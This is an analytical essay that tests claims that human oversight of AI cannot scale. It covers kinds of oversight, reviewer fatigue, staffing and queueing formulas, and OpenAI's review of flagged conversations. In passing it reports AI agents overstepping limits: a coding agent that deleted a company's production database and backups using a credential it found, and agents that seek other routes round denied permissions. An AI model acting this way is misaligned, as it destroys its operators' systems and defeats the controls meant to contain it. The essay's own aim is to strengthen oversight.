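# When AI firms claim human oversight cannot scale, and how to test that claim

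## What AI firms claim about human oversight, and why

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement that lets a person check, stop, change or correct what the system does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and vendors promise it to customers, usually as "human in the loop". In 2026, several senior people at firms that build or sell AI said that human oversight cannot keep up with the products. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in June that people who must repeatedly approve or reject an AI system's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

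Most of the argument concerns AI agents, programs that take a goal in ordinary language, plan the steps, and carry them out by running code, editing files or using websites and accounts. It also covers older systems, such as models that score card payments for fraud. Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells software for governing other AI, applied the claim to both in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (SiliconANGLE, January 2026). He wrote that AI systems make millions of decisions per second, so the idea that people can supervise them one decision at a time is "a comforting fiction". He also dismissed weekly reviews and sampled audits. He would have people set the rules and handle the cases that monitoring software escalates to them.

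Kazim's claim is much broader than Brandwine's. Brandwine described what happens to somebody who has to click "approve" all day. Evidence that such a person makes mistakes does not show that a sampled audit is useless, so a reader who wants to test either claim must first ask which kind of oversight the speaker means.

### Kinds of oversight

"Human in the loop" is little help with that question, because people use the phrase for very different arrangements. Gurtu (2026), in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, distinguishes approving an action beforehand, interrupting it while it is under way, and reading a log afterward. Gurtu, who runs an AI company, thinks most vendors who use the phrase offer less than it suggests. His list is incomplete because it leaves out what happens after a case has gone wrong.

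An approval gate is a point where the system waits for a person to say yes or no. In an example from the software vendor Exterro, an agent pays refunds of up to $500 on its own, and any larger refund needs a person's approval.

In live monitoring, someone watches the system at work and can step in. For example, a shopper might let an agent fill an online basket, see it picking the wrong things and take over the browser. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users they were "always in control", because ChatGPT would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, uses that promise as its example of what the industry expects of users.

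Review afterwards means a person examines what the system has already done, as when a supervisor reads twenty of yesterday's chatbot conversations. It is too late to help those twenty customers, but it can reveal a fault that would have harmed many more.

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise. For example, a chatbot that cannot settle a disputed phone bill hands the customer to a billing specialist. Escalation can happen before, during or after the system acts, and it only works if a person or software notices that the case is hard.

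An appeal starts when the affected person asks for another look at a decision. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* lists cases in which people might want one: a hiring filter screens out a candidate, a lender turns down an application after an AI-assisted credit score, or a customer-service system automatically closes a complaint.

Remediation is putting right harm already done, usually something small like refunding a wrong charge. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a more serious case. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform that serves car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore service thirty hours later.

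Passi and Singh add steering, by which they mean setting an agent's task, permissions and limits before it starts. Steering shapes what the agent does, but it doesn't involve reviewing individual cases. Much of what companies now propose in place of approval gates is steering.

These arrangements require very different amounts of work. A company that could never approve ten million actions a day might easily hear the few hundred appeals they lead to.

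### Five reasons

People who say that oversight cannot scale tend to give several reasons at once. There are at least five, and they need different evidence.

The most familiar argument is sheer volume. Kazim notes that a single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, and TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points to companies that will soon run thousands of agents. These figures don't measure how many decisions need a person, which is what matters. Nearly all of a fraud model's decisions let ordinary payments through. Useful evidence would be a firm's own logs, sorted by how much harm each type of action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

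Hiring more reviewers helps when there are too many cases, but not when there is too little time for each one. Ten thousand reviewers can divide a long queue among themselves, but none of them can read a transaction in fifty milliseconds. Time is a serious constraint in computer security, where attackers now use AI that makes decisions "at machine-speed", according to *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A defender who waits for human approval may well lose. Elsewhere, one could test the claim by measuring how soon after the system's decision the harm becomes permanent, and by asking what problems a pause would cause. A customer can wait a day for a large refund, for example. Lack of time is an argument only against approval gates and live monitoring, since appeals and remediation begin after the event.

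When a company says human oversight cannot scale, it may also mean that scaling it would not be profitable, which is a different claim and perhaps an honest one. In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) expects that many uses of agents, including AI lawyers and doctors, might not be profitable if companies had to answer for what the agents say and do. He is content with that outcome. Testing a company's claim about cost requires comparing wages and minutes per case with revenue per case and the harm that checking would prevent.

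When a company does no checking, users often have to check the output themselves or bear the consequences of its errors. Google argued before a German court that people could check its AI search summaries for themselves. Schneier reports that the court rejected that defence in June 2026 and held Google liable for the summaries.

Brandwine's own reason is that reviewers perform badly. Much of this is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, most of them harmless. Effort alone does not solve the problem. The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but not in the way that would have exposed the hidden defect. If reviewers really are this poor, hiring more of them would help little, and their approval may give false reassurance. The direct evidence is a seeded test, in which someone slips known bad cases into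 a reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. The result has to be compared with the alternatives, because a reviewer who catches only half the bad cases is still more effective than an automatic filter that catches a third.

The last reason is users' privacy. A reviewer has to read what somebody wrote, bought or asked about, which can itself be a harm. The strength of this reason depends on how much a reviewer must see to judge a case, and whether the firm can hide the rest. Sometimes it can. For example, Microsoft's tool for investigating employees who may be leaking data replaces names with pseudonyms by default, limits access by role and keeps an audit record. The privacy objection is strongest against reading private conversations at random and very weak against reviewing appeals, because the person concerned has asked for someone to look.

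### Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM

The Next Web presented Brandwine's interview as part of a consensus with Google, Microsoft and IBM. CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) described four of the largest technology companies as "reaching the same position in the same month". The companies' statements do not support this, because the Google remark dates from April and the four companies were mostly talking about different things.

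Amazon comes closest to making the claim as critics usually describe it. Brandwine draws on an idea from safety research, the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. His example is a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually misses a real emergency. This is a fair description of approval fatigue, but it supports reducing false alarms at least as strongly as it supports removing human approval. It is also a weak argument against an approval gate that stops the system twice a week for something that matters.

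Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end" in its place. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs record which employee it acted for, and that employee answers for an outage even if they did not approve the step that caused it. Software also restricts agents through fixed bans on destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Brandwine concedes that agents get round such limits. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to delete it, and he reports much better results from telling it why the deletion would do damage. The PocketOS agent got its access in a similar way, by finding a credential in a file unrelated to its task. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, quotes Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for agentic AI at Amazon's cloud division, as saying of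 agents running without proper guardrails that "we may be flying blind".

Naming a responsible employee determines who is accountable for the damage, but it gives nobody a chance to catch the error beforehand. By the definition used here, it becomes oversight only when someone adds a way to check, stop or repair. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* reports that Amazon sells an AI recruiter that conducts voice interviews with no human in the loop, so the company also has a commercial interest in the matter. That is a reason to ask for Brandwine's numbers, though not to think he is wrong.

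Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, told reporters in April that the company's cyber defence had moved from a human-led strategy, through one with a human in the loop, to "an AI-led defence strategy that's overseen by humans". Agents do the routine work at machine speed and people supervise them. Google has since gone further. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026), published in September, describes agents that scan every code change the company deploys on its infrastructure. The argument from time is strongest in cyber defence because the attackers are automated too. It does not carry over to the rejection of a job applicant, where there is no automated attack to keep up with.

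The position of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is less clear. The Next Web reported in June that he wanted companies to build AI systems that learn from each use, and contrasted this with putting a human checkpoint at every step. The contrast may be the reporter's rather than Nadella's. TechRadar's *'The last thing any of us want'* (2026) quotes a passage from his essay in which he wants every organisation to "own the learning loop that encodes its institutional knowledge". In that passage he worries that a few AI models will absorb the value of whole industries, and he does not mention human approvals.

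Nadella addressed oversight directly in October, writing in an article on X that someone with the right authority must be able to pause a model or switch it off at any point, even halfway through a task. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) sets out his seven principles. Companies should treat an AI model like a powerful insider who might err or come under an attacker's control, no model should check its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Together, these principles amount to live monitoring plus later review. Passi and Singh would add that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it.

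According to The Next Web, IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that merely putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". The phrase suggests a company using an employee's nominal approval to shift blame away from itself. IBM's own guidance is more favorable to oversight than this warning suggests. In *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, its Responsible Technology Board calls for both human oversight and accountability throughout a system's life. In *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, written for IBM, Slocum (2026) asks companies to be able to say which humans own a process and, where necessary, which of them consented while it was running, and such consent is in effect an approval gate.

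Elsewhere, in *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, IBM says that when people move from approving an agent's steps to supervising it from outside, the accountable person is whoever signed off on using it. The difficulty is that people may then answer for systems they do not fully control, as two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers in one of IBM's own surveys said they already do (IBM, 2026). Amazon's scheme could have the same problem.

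### The case that products make oversight fail

Critics of these companies accept much of what Brandwine observed but dispute the cause. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies currently develop and deploy agents undermines effective oversight. They say that supervising such a system wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs, and that designers have done little to prevent this. Passi and Singh argue that builders and policymakers treat the user as the safety mechanism without giving that user the authority or resources to do the job, which leaves the user better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm. Samir Passi worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

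Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a European Commission forum that does not represent the Commission's views, gives a harsher version. It claims that companies deploy unstable systems, describe the resulting failures as a problem of scaling oversight, and then sell automated governance platforms, built on the same kind of model, as the solution. Kazim responds to such suspicions by saying that the monitoring AI must be independent of the system it watches, under rules that humans set. A buyer could test whether two products built on similar models fail independently by checking whether the monitor misses the same cases that the agent gets wrong.

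The disagreement between Brandwine and Mitchell's group can also be tested. Both expect a tired person facing a long run of approval prompts to do badly. They disagree about how the same person would do with fewer prompts, better information and time to think. Amazon's case for relying on other controls would be much stronger if reviewers still missed most of the bad actions under those conditions. If they caught most of them, the product would be largely at fault, and the company that designed it could change it.

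## Stating the claim precisely and working out the staff and cost

"Human oversight cannot scale" may be true of one oversight arrangement and false of another in the same product. Filling in six blanks is usually enough to turn it into a claim that a test could show to be false.

1. Which decisions does the claim cover? Everything a chatbot writes is a very different queue from every refund above $500.
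2. What would the person do? Approving every case beforehand is a much bigger job than hearing appeals.
3. What coverage does the claim assume? In other words, what share of those cases would a person look at?
4. How soon would the person have to act?
5. How good would the work have to be? One standard is that reviewers catch nine in ten harmful cases. Another is that they agree with a specialist as often as two specialists agree with each other.
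6. What would happen otherwise? The alternative could be a software filter, no check at all, or a product that the firm never releases.

The last two are easy to forget and can change the answer. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that must review AI-assisted submissions, gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. An agency that promises to be as accurate as before therefore needs fewer staff than one that promises no more victims than before.

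### Rewriting a real statement

The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that reads ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up with the disturbing content". Those are a journalist's words, but a company could use them in its defence, and they omit most of the details a precise claim needs.

"Disturbing content" could mean almost anything. One narrow reading is conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI has estimated how many users have them. For every such user, a person would read the conversation after ChatGPT has replied and decide whether somebody outside should help. According to the headline, the team reads the chats too late, so the time limit must be short, and ten minutes is a reasonable guess.

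The standard for reviewers is harder to choose. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress and agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Judging replies is slightly different from judging danger, but it would be odd to demand much more consistency from reviewers than from clinicians. The alternative to human review is what ChatGPT already does on its own, which includes pointing the user to a crisis line.

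The rewritten claim is that OpenAI's present team cannot read, within ten minutes, every conversation in which a user shows explicit signs of suicidal planning, decide as consistently as clinicians whether to bring in outside help, and get better results than ChatGPT's automatic response. That may well be true, but a tiny team's failure is weak evidence about what a large one could do. The next step is to calculate how large a team the work would need.

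### The staffing formula

The basic calculation is:

reviewers = cases × share reviewed × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

Cases and productive minutes must cover the same period. Suppose a shop's chatbot closes 20,000 complaints a week, the shop wants a person to read 5% of them, and each review takes six minutes. The reviews take 6,000 minutes a week. A reviewer with 30 productive hours a week has 1,800 minutes, so the shop needs 3.3 reviewers, or four in practice.

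A firm that wants a frightening answer can inflate every term.

Cases are the decisions named in the first blank, and the easiest way to mislead is to count them in the wrong unit. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users. Those rates give roughly one million users and nearly nine million messages a week. The message count is higher partly because it includes vaguer signs, and partly because one distressed person can send dozens of messages. A firm that budgeted five minutes for each message would be paying reviewers to reread the same conversations.

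Coverage is the share of cases reviewed. Firms can overstate how much coverage oversight needs by assuming that it means reviewing everything. Critics can make the opposite mistake by assuming that reviewing every flagged case covers every harmful one. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, this was usually because the classifier, the software that sorts messages by risk, had underestimated how serious the content was.

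Minutes per case should include reading, deciding, recording the reason and any follow-up. The figure will be too high if the firm times reviewers who read a long chat from the top when software could take them to the worrying passage. It can also be too low if reviewers are rushed. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

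Productive minutes are the working time left in a week after breaks, training, meetings and counselling. Thirty productive hours in a forty-hour week is an assumption, and a firm could argue for twenty. Naito suggests settling this with operational records, by plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload and setting the limit below the point where errors start to rise.

### Two queues at ChatGPT

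The claim that human oversight cannot scale looks obviously true if oversight means reading every message. OpenAI's latest disclosed volume is still 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a compilation by the marketing company Superlines. At 30 seconds per message, reading them all would take about 21 million hours a day. That would require 4.9 million reviewers, each working 30 productive hours a week.

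The true number is probably higher, because ChatGPT has grown since mid-2025. OpenAI has reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item published by DoNews in December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. If each user still sends as many messages as in mid-2025, the total is about 4.3 billion a day and the job needs 8.3 million reviewers. That may still be low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

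If 0.15% of 1.2 billion weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, the crisis queue would contain 1.8 million people a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 150,000 hours, which is work for 5,000 reviewers. Reading every message, even at the old volume, would take almost a thousand times as long.

The 5,000 is a rough figure. OpenAI warned that its estimate might change materially as its methods and users changed, and the 0.15% dates from October 2025. The five minutes is also an assumption, and at 20 minutes the team would need 20,000 people. Software must also find the 1.8 million people first, and if only one in five of its flags is right, reviewers have five times as many conversations to read. The number of staff also depends on how the first blank is filled. OpenAI estimated that a further 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and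 including them would add 840,000 people a week, minus any overlap with the 1.8 million.

A company could get a much larger number from plausible assumptions. If it allowed ten minutes per case and 20 productive hours a week, the estimate would rise from 5,000 reviewers to 15,000. Anyone who publishes a staffing estimate should include the four inputs so that others can change them.

### Adding a deadline

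The formula gives the number of people needed to finish a week's work in a week. It does not account for when cases arrive, which matters if somebody has to look at each one within ten minutes.

Suppose a small team receives an average of 24 cases an hour and each takes five minutes to review, which is two hours of work every hour. Two reviewers could keep up if cases arrived at perfectly regular intervals and each took exactly five minutes, but real cases bunch together. A reviewer who is idle at ten past the hour can't save that time for a rush at half past, so with two reviewers the queue tends to grow without limit.

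The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang solved this problem for telephone exchanges in 1917. Engineers call his result the Erlang C formula. It needs the workload A, which is the hours of work that arrive per hour, and the number of reviewers on duty, N, which must be larger than A. First calculate

Q = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Then

chance that a case has to wait = Q ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + Q)

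and the average wait is that chance multiplied by the minutes per case and divided by N − A.

With A = 2 and three reviewers, Q is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ 1 = 4. The other terms add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the chance of waiting is 4 ÷ (4 + 5), or 44%. The average wait is 0.44 × 5 ÷ 1, about 2.2 minutes. A fourth reviewer cuts the chance of waiting to 17% and the average wait to 26 seconds, but the team then has four people on duty for two people's work.

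Large teams need proportionally much less spare staff, because random swings in workload grow roughly with the square root of the workload. The crisis queue's 150,000 hours a week come to 893 hours of work per hour, around the clock. The square root of 893 is about 30, so a typical swing is 3% of the load, compared with about 70% for a workload of two. With 923 people on duty, 3% more than the minimum of 893, about 22% of cases would have to wait, and those would wait around ten seconds on average.

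Covering those 30 extra places around the clock adds about 170 people to the 5,000, so a ten-minute limit on starting a review is a poor reason to call the crisis queue impossible. But the same limit could double the wage bill for a small firm with a handful of reviewers.

Erlang's formula assumes a steady average rate, independent arrivals, and cases that stay in the queue until somebody takes them. If evening traffic runs at twice the average, the firm needs about 1,800 people on duty in the evening and fewer at dawn. When a news event distresses many users at once, arrivals are no longer independent, and the formula underestimates the staff needed. Extra staff also cannot shorten the five-minute review.

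### From staff to money

Published wages for this work are scarce. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya earned under $2 an hour, in difficult conditions, for helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. That figure is a useful lower bound but not a recommended wage, and it excludes whatever the outsourcing company charged on top. The table below compares it with an assumed $40 an hour, meant to cover pay, management, office space and counselling for a trained reviewer. Both columns assume 30 productive hours out of every 40 paid.

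| | Reading every message | Reviewing crisis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2.5 billion a day | 1.8 million a week |
| Time per case | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Reviewers | 4.9 million | 5,000 |
| Yearly cost at $2 an hour | $20 billion | $21 million |
| Yearly cost at $40 an hour | $404 billion | $416 million |

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to a statistics page from the software vendor Panto. Reading every message would cost about sixteen times that revenue at $40 an hour, and still four-fifths of it at $2 an hour. Reading only the crisis queue would cost 1.7% of revenue at $40 an hour.

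Each crisis review costs about $4.44. Spread over all 1.2 billion weekly users, the programme costs 35 cents per user per year. The revenue figure is about $28 per weekly user, based on the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI has to pay for computing and staff out of that $28, so 35 cents is a real expense, but it is hard to call it unaffordable.

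A firm's revenue determines whether it can afford human review, but whether the money would be well spent depends on how much harm review prevents. Suppose preventing a death is worth $10 million, which is in the range that US regulators use when they weigh safety rules. The $416 million programme would then pay for itself if it prevented 42 deaths a year among roughly 94 million reviews. Only deaths that ChatGPT's automatic response would have failed to prevent should count. The calculation should also subtract the harm that reviewers cause, for example by sending police to somebody who was writing a short story, or by discouraging people from talking about suicidal thoughts at all. Nobody has published the figures needed to finish this calculation, which are the number of additional deaths that review would prevent and the amount of harm it would cause.

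A company weighs the costs and benefits differently, because most of the harm falls on other people. That harm costs the company money through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. By February 2026 a Californian court had grouped a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI expected more cases. If courts make a company pay for harm, a review programme that looked unprofitable may cost less than operating without one.

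### "Impossible" or "we would rather not pay"

A firm can fairly call human oversight impossible if approvals must happen faster than a person can read, if the design needs more qualified people than exist, or if reviewers would miss most bad cases even under good conditions.

Reading every ChatGPT message would take 4.9 million people. Enough people exist to do it, but the product would lose enormous sums at today's prices. A company can reasonably refuse for that reason, and customers would probably agree. Staffing the crisis queue would cost only a small share of revenue, so refusing to do it reflects a choice about priorities.

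Asking the firm at what price per case it would do the task helps to tell these situations apart. If it can name a price, the task is possible and the argument is about who should pay. Otherwise, it should be able to say which of the six blanks contains a requirement that no amount of money could meet.

What a company looks for is also evidence. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company therefore had staff looking for some dangers in conversations and not others, partly because of a legal duty. It would be unfair to infer that it had considered searching for distress or self-harm and rejected the idea because of cost.

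People also read ChatGPT conversations for commercial reasons. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to report that people were reading users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some chats contained sensitive personal information. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, put the number of contractors on the project in the hundreds. That is well short of 5,000, and improving a model involves no ten-minute deadline. But OpenAI would find it hard to argue against people reading private chats in principle.

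### Limits that money does not remove at once

Some shortages last for years even when the money is there, and a fair test has to allow for them.

Specialists are the clearest example. OpenAI's network of physicians and psychologists had nearly 300 members in 2025, and more than 170 of them worked on its mental health research over several months. Psychiatrists and psychologists in the group compared more than 1,800 model responses in serious situations. The crisis queue receives a thousand times that many people every week. If a clinician spent 20 minutes on every case, OpenAI would need 20,000 clinicians working full time. If trained reviewers passed only one case in a hundred to a clinician, it would need 200. The shortage of specialists therefore rules out having clinicians review every case, but having them review only the cases that trained reviewers pass on looks quite practical.

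Reviewing cases in many languages splits the large pool of reviewers that made the deadline cheap to meet. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. If a language has one million weekly users, and they show signs of suicidal planning at the same rate as everybody else, they produce 1,500 cases a week, or 125 hours of review. Four or five people could read that much, but keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes nearly six. Even then, by Erlang's formula, the average case would wait about 15 minutes. A second person on duty cuts the wait to 48 seconds and raises the team to eleven. Machine translation would let the firm pool its reviewers again, though a reviewer might then miss slang or a euphemism for suicide.

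Reviewers who read about suicide all day may become distressed or numb, and may leave. If they can safely spend only 15 hours a week on such conversations, the firm needs 10,000 reviewers instead of 5,000, with the rest of their time going to other tasks. If half of them leave every year, the firm must recruit and train 5,000 people a year to replace them. Better pay helps to keep reviewers, but it doesn't make the material less upsetting.

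Recruiting reviewers takes time. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. At the same 0.15% rate, those users would add 300,000 cases a week and require about 830 more reviewers. A company that already trains thousands of reviewers could probably take them on, but one starting with a tiny group would fall behind for a while, whatever its budget.

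### When the load grows faster than the staff

This last problem leads to the strongest form of the claim. The calculations above describe only a single week. If the work grows by a percentage every year while the staff grows by a fixed number, the work must eventually exceed what the staff can handle. Naito proves this for reviewers in fields where errors do serious harm, such as patent examination, litigation and peer review.

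Naito writes V for the number of submissions that require review, L for the reviewer time each one needs, and C for the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only while V × L is no greater than C. The load V × L grows at a compound rate g, so after t years it is (1 + g)ᵗ times its starting size. Capacity grows in a straight line, by a fraction a of its original size each year. If capacity starts out s times as large as the load, the system overflows when

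(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + at)

Taking logarithms shows why this must happen. The left side becomes t × ln(1 + g), which rises in a straight line, while the right side becomes ln(s) + ln(1 + at), which rises ever more slowly. If the reviewers start with spare capacity, the left side overtakes the right exactly once, however large s and a are.

For example, suppose a review team starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds staff equal to 15% of its original size every year, while the load grows by 30% a year. Reviewers run out of time after about 4.7 years. Starting with four times the capacity needed delays this to 8.4 years. With the original staffing plan, halving the load's growth to 15% delays it to 12.5 years. Naito's general point is that a bigger team or a one-off cut in work adds limited time, while slowing the growth adds much more. With a fixed team and 30% growth, doubling the team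 adds 2.6 years and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4.

Submissions have surged in some places. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI drafting. The mathematics is also correct, and Naito calls it elementary. The test should check whether its assumptions fit the firm that invokes it.

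The first assumption to check is that capacity grows linearly. Naito says that hiring achieves linear growth "at best", but also proves that if capacity grows at the same compound rate as the load, or faster, the load never catches up. A patent office on a fixed budget may be stuck with linear growth, but a company whose revenue rises with its users can hire in proportion to them. If reviewing crisis cases costs 35 cents per user this year, it will cost about the same per user when there are twice as many, as long as wages hold steady and enough people want the job.

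Compound growth also cannot continue forever. ChatGPT had 900 million active users in February and 1.2 billion in the autumn, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the 1 billion milestone in July. At that rate, roughly 50% a year, its users would outnumber the world's population in under five years. Crisis cases depend mainly on the number of people, so their growth must slow. Naito's argument is much stronger for the actions that AI agents take, because one person can run a thousand agents and the number of actions is therefore not limited by population.

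The most important question is whether the work per submission can fall. Naito divides this work into identifying what kind of statement the reviewer is reading, judging it, and responding. He argues that more accurate AI may reduce the work of judging but does little to reduce the other two. In his simulation, the work per submission grows by 10% to 40% a year, and adding reviewers alone typically fails after five years. He says he has no direct evidence for that range. When he assumes that the work per submission stays flat, adding reviewers still fails in most runs, but limiting the number of submissions keeps the load within capacity for the full 30 years.

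The proof does not rule out the work per case falling every year. If cases grow 30% a year, reviewers would have to spend about 23% less time on each one every year to keep the total workload constant. That is plausible for a few years, as software gets better at finding the relevant passage and filling in the record. After ten years, however, a five-minute review would have shrunk to 22 seconds, which is too short for a real review. Naito is therefore right that faster reading cannot keep up indefinitely.

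Reducing the share that people review is a better answer where the task allows it. The proof's premise is that every submission in V needs an accountable person's attention. That is reasonable for patents, because each one gives somebody a legal right, but not for most chatbot replies. A random sample of a few thousand replies gives almost as good an estimate of the system's error rate for ten billion messages as for ten million. Naito objects to letting AI check AI because somebody must then verify the checker. That is true, but people can verify the checker by sampling too, and the sample need not grow with the traffic. The objection still holds when a single missed case could be catastrophic, since a sample will probably not contain it.

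A company that cites the proof should also accept Naito's remedy, which is to keep human review and limit how much enters it. He would limit submissions per verified person and cap reviewers' hours, so that an overload produces a visible queue instead of careless approvals. The queue can still grow without end if too much gets in, and in his simulation more than 90% of demand exceeds capacity by year 20 whichever strategy the institution chooses. Limiting intake would be a hard choice for a court, because people have a right to be heard. It is easier for a firm that sells AI agents, which can limit how many irreversible actions its customers' agents take in a day and raise the limit as it hires reviewers.

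## Checking the claim against what the firm already does

The review a firm already runs is often an easier starting point than a staffing estimate, which depends on guesses about a programme that does not exist yet. If the firm's staff examine cases in one product, country or customer tier, the firm has shown that it can do at least that much, and it needs a specific reason why it cannot do the same for the rest.

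Suppose a software company lets business customers ask a person to reconsider a suspended account, but sends free users an automated reply. The company can hardly argue that people are unable to judge suspensions, but it could argue that free users file fifty times as many requests, that many of them write in languages its staff can't read, or that they bring in too little money to pay for a reviewer. These reasons are specific to free users, and the company's records would confirm or refute them.

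A simple way to compare is to fill in the six blanks twice, once for the review the firm provides and once for the review it says it cannot provide. A large difference in volume may be a good reason for not providing the second. If the only difference is that one group has a legal right to review, the firm could offer review to the others too and has chosen not to.

Existing review proves less than this if the reviewers do it badly, because extending poor review to more people achieves little.

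### How OpenAI reviews flagged conversations

OpenAI runs several kinds of human review and makes different promises about each. Its post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes its search for users who may be planning violence.

OpenAI uses software to classify users' text by risk and compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. When the software flags an account or conversation, trained reviewers examine it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to investigators, a stage OpenAI reserves for "a limited subset of cases". Investigators apply structured criteria and get help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Banned users can appeal,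 and OpenAI says it reviews those appeals.

On this account a person looks at every flag. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says only that the team "may review flagged content". If the company reads every flag, it must hire more reviewers or make its software less sensitive when flags increase, but under the weaker wording it can leave some unread. Neither page gives the number of flags or reviewers, so an outsider cannot tell which description is closer to the truth.

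Even so, the April post shows that OpenAI's reviewers judge danger from transcripts, so the company cannot argue that nobody can. It could still argue that there are too many transcripts for people to review, but assessing that argument would require the missing numbers.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI made a much more exact promise on 7 May in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user can name a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they agree the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message with no details from the chat.

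This is an approval gate, because no notification goes out until a person approves it. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. The announcement came out on the first day, so it couldn't report how often the team meets that target, but six months of results should exist by now.

OpenAI does not say how many people have signed up, but the staffing method can still give a sense of scale. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users have a trusted contact, and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Reviewing those 18,000 cases for five minutes each would take 1,500 hours a week, or 8.9 hours of work arriving every hour. Erlang's formula gives an average wait of about three minutes with ten reviewers on duty, and keeping ten on duty around the clock takes 56 people. Users who sign up may well be at higher risk than average, and if their rate were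 five times as high, the team would need about 260 people.

So a fairly small team could plausibly keep the promise at that level of enrolment. Offering the same review to every user would require the 5,000 people estimated earlier. The two groups therefore do differ in volume, though the cost per case is about the same.

Another difference is that OpenAI has nobody to notify when a user has not named anyone. A reviewer who found that user in danger could do little besides call the emergency services. The April post mentions a similar arrangement for teenagers whose parents have linked accounts, in which reviewers help decide whether to alert the parents. In both cases, OpenAI uses human reviewers where there is someone suitable to notify. That is a sensible reason to begin with those users, but it has nothing to do with whether human review can scale.

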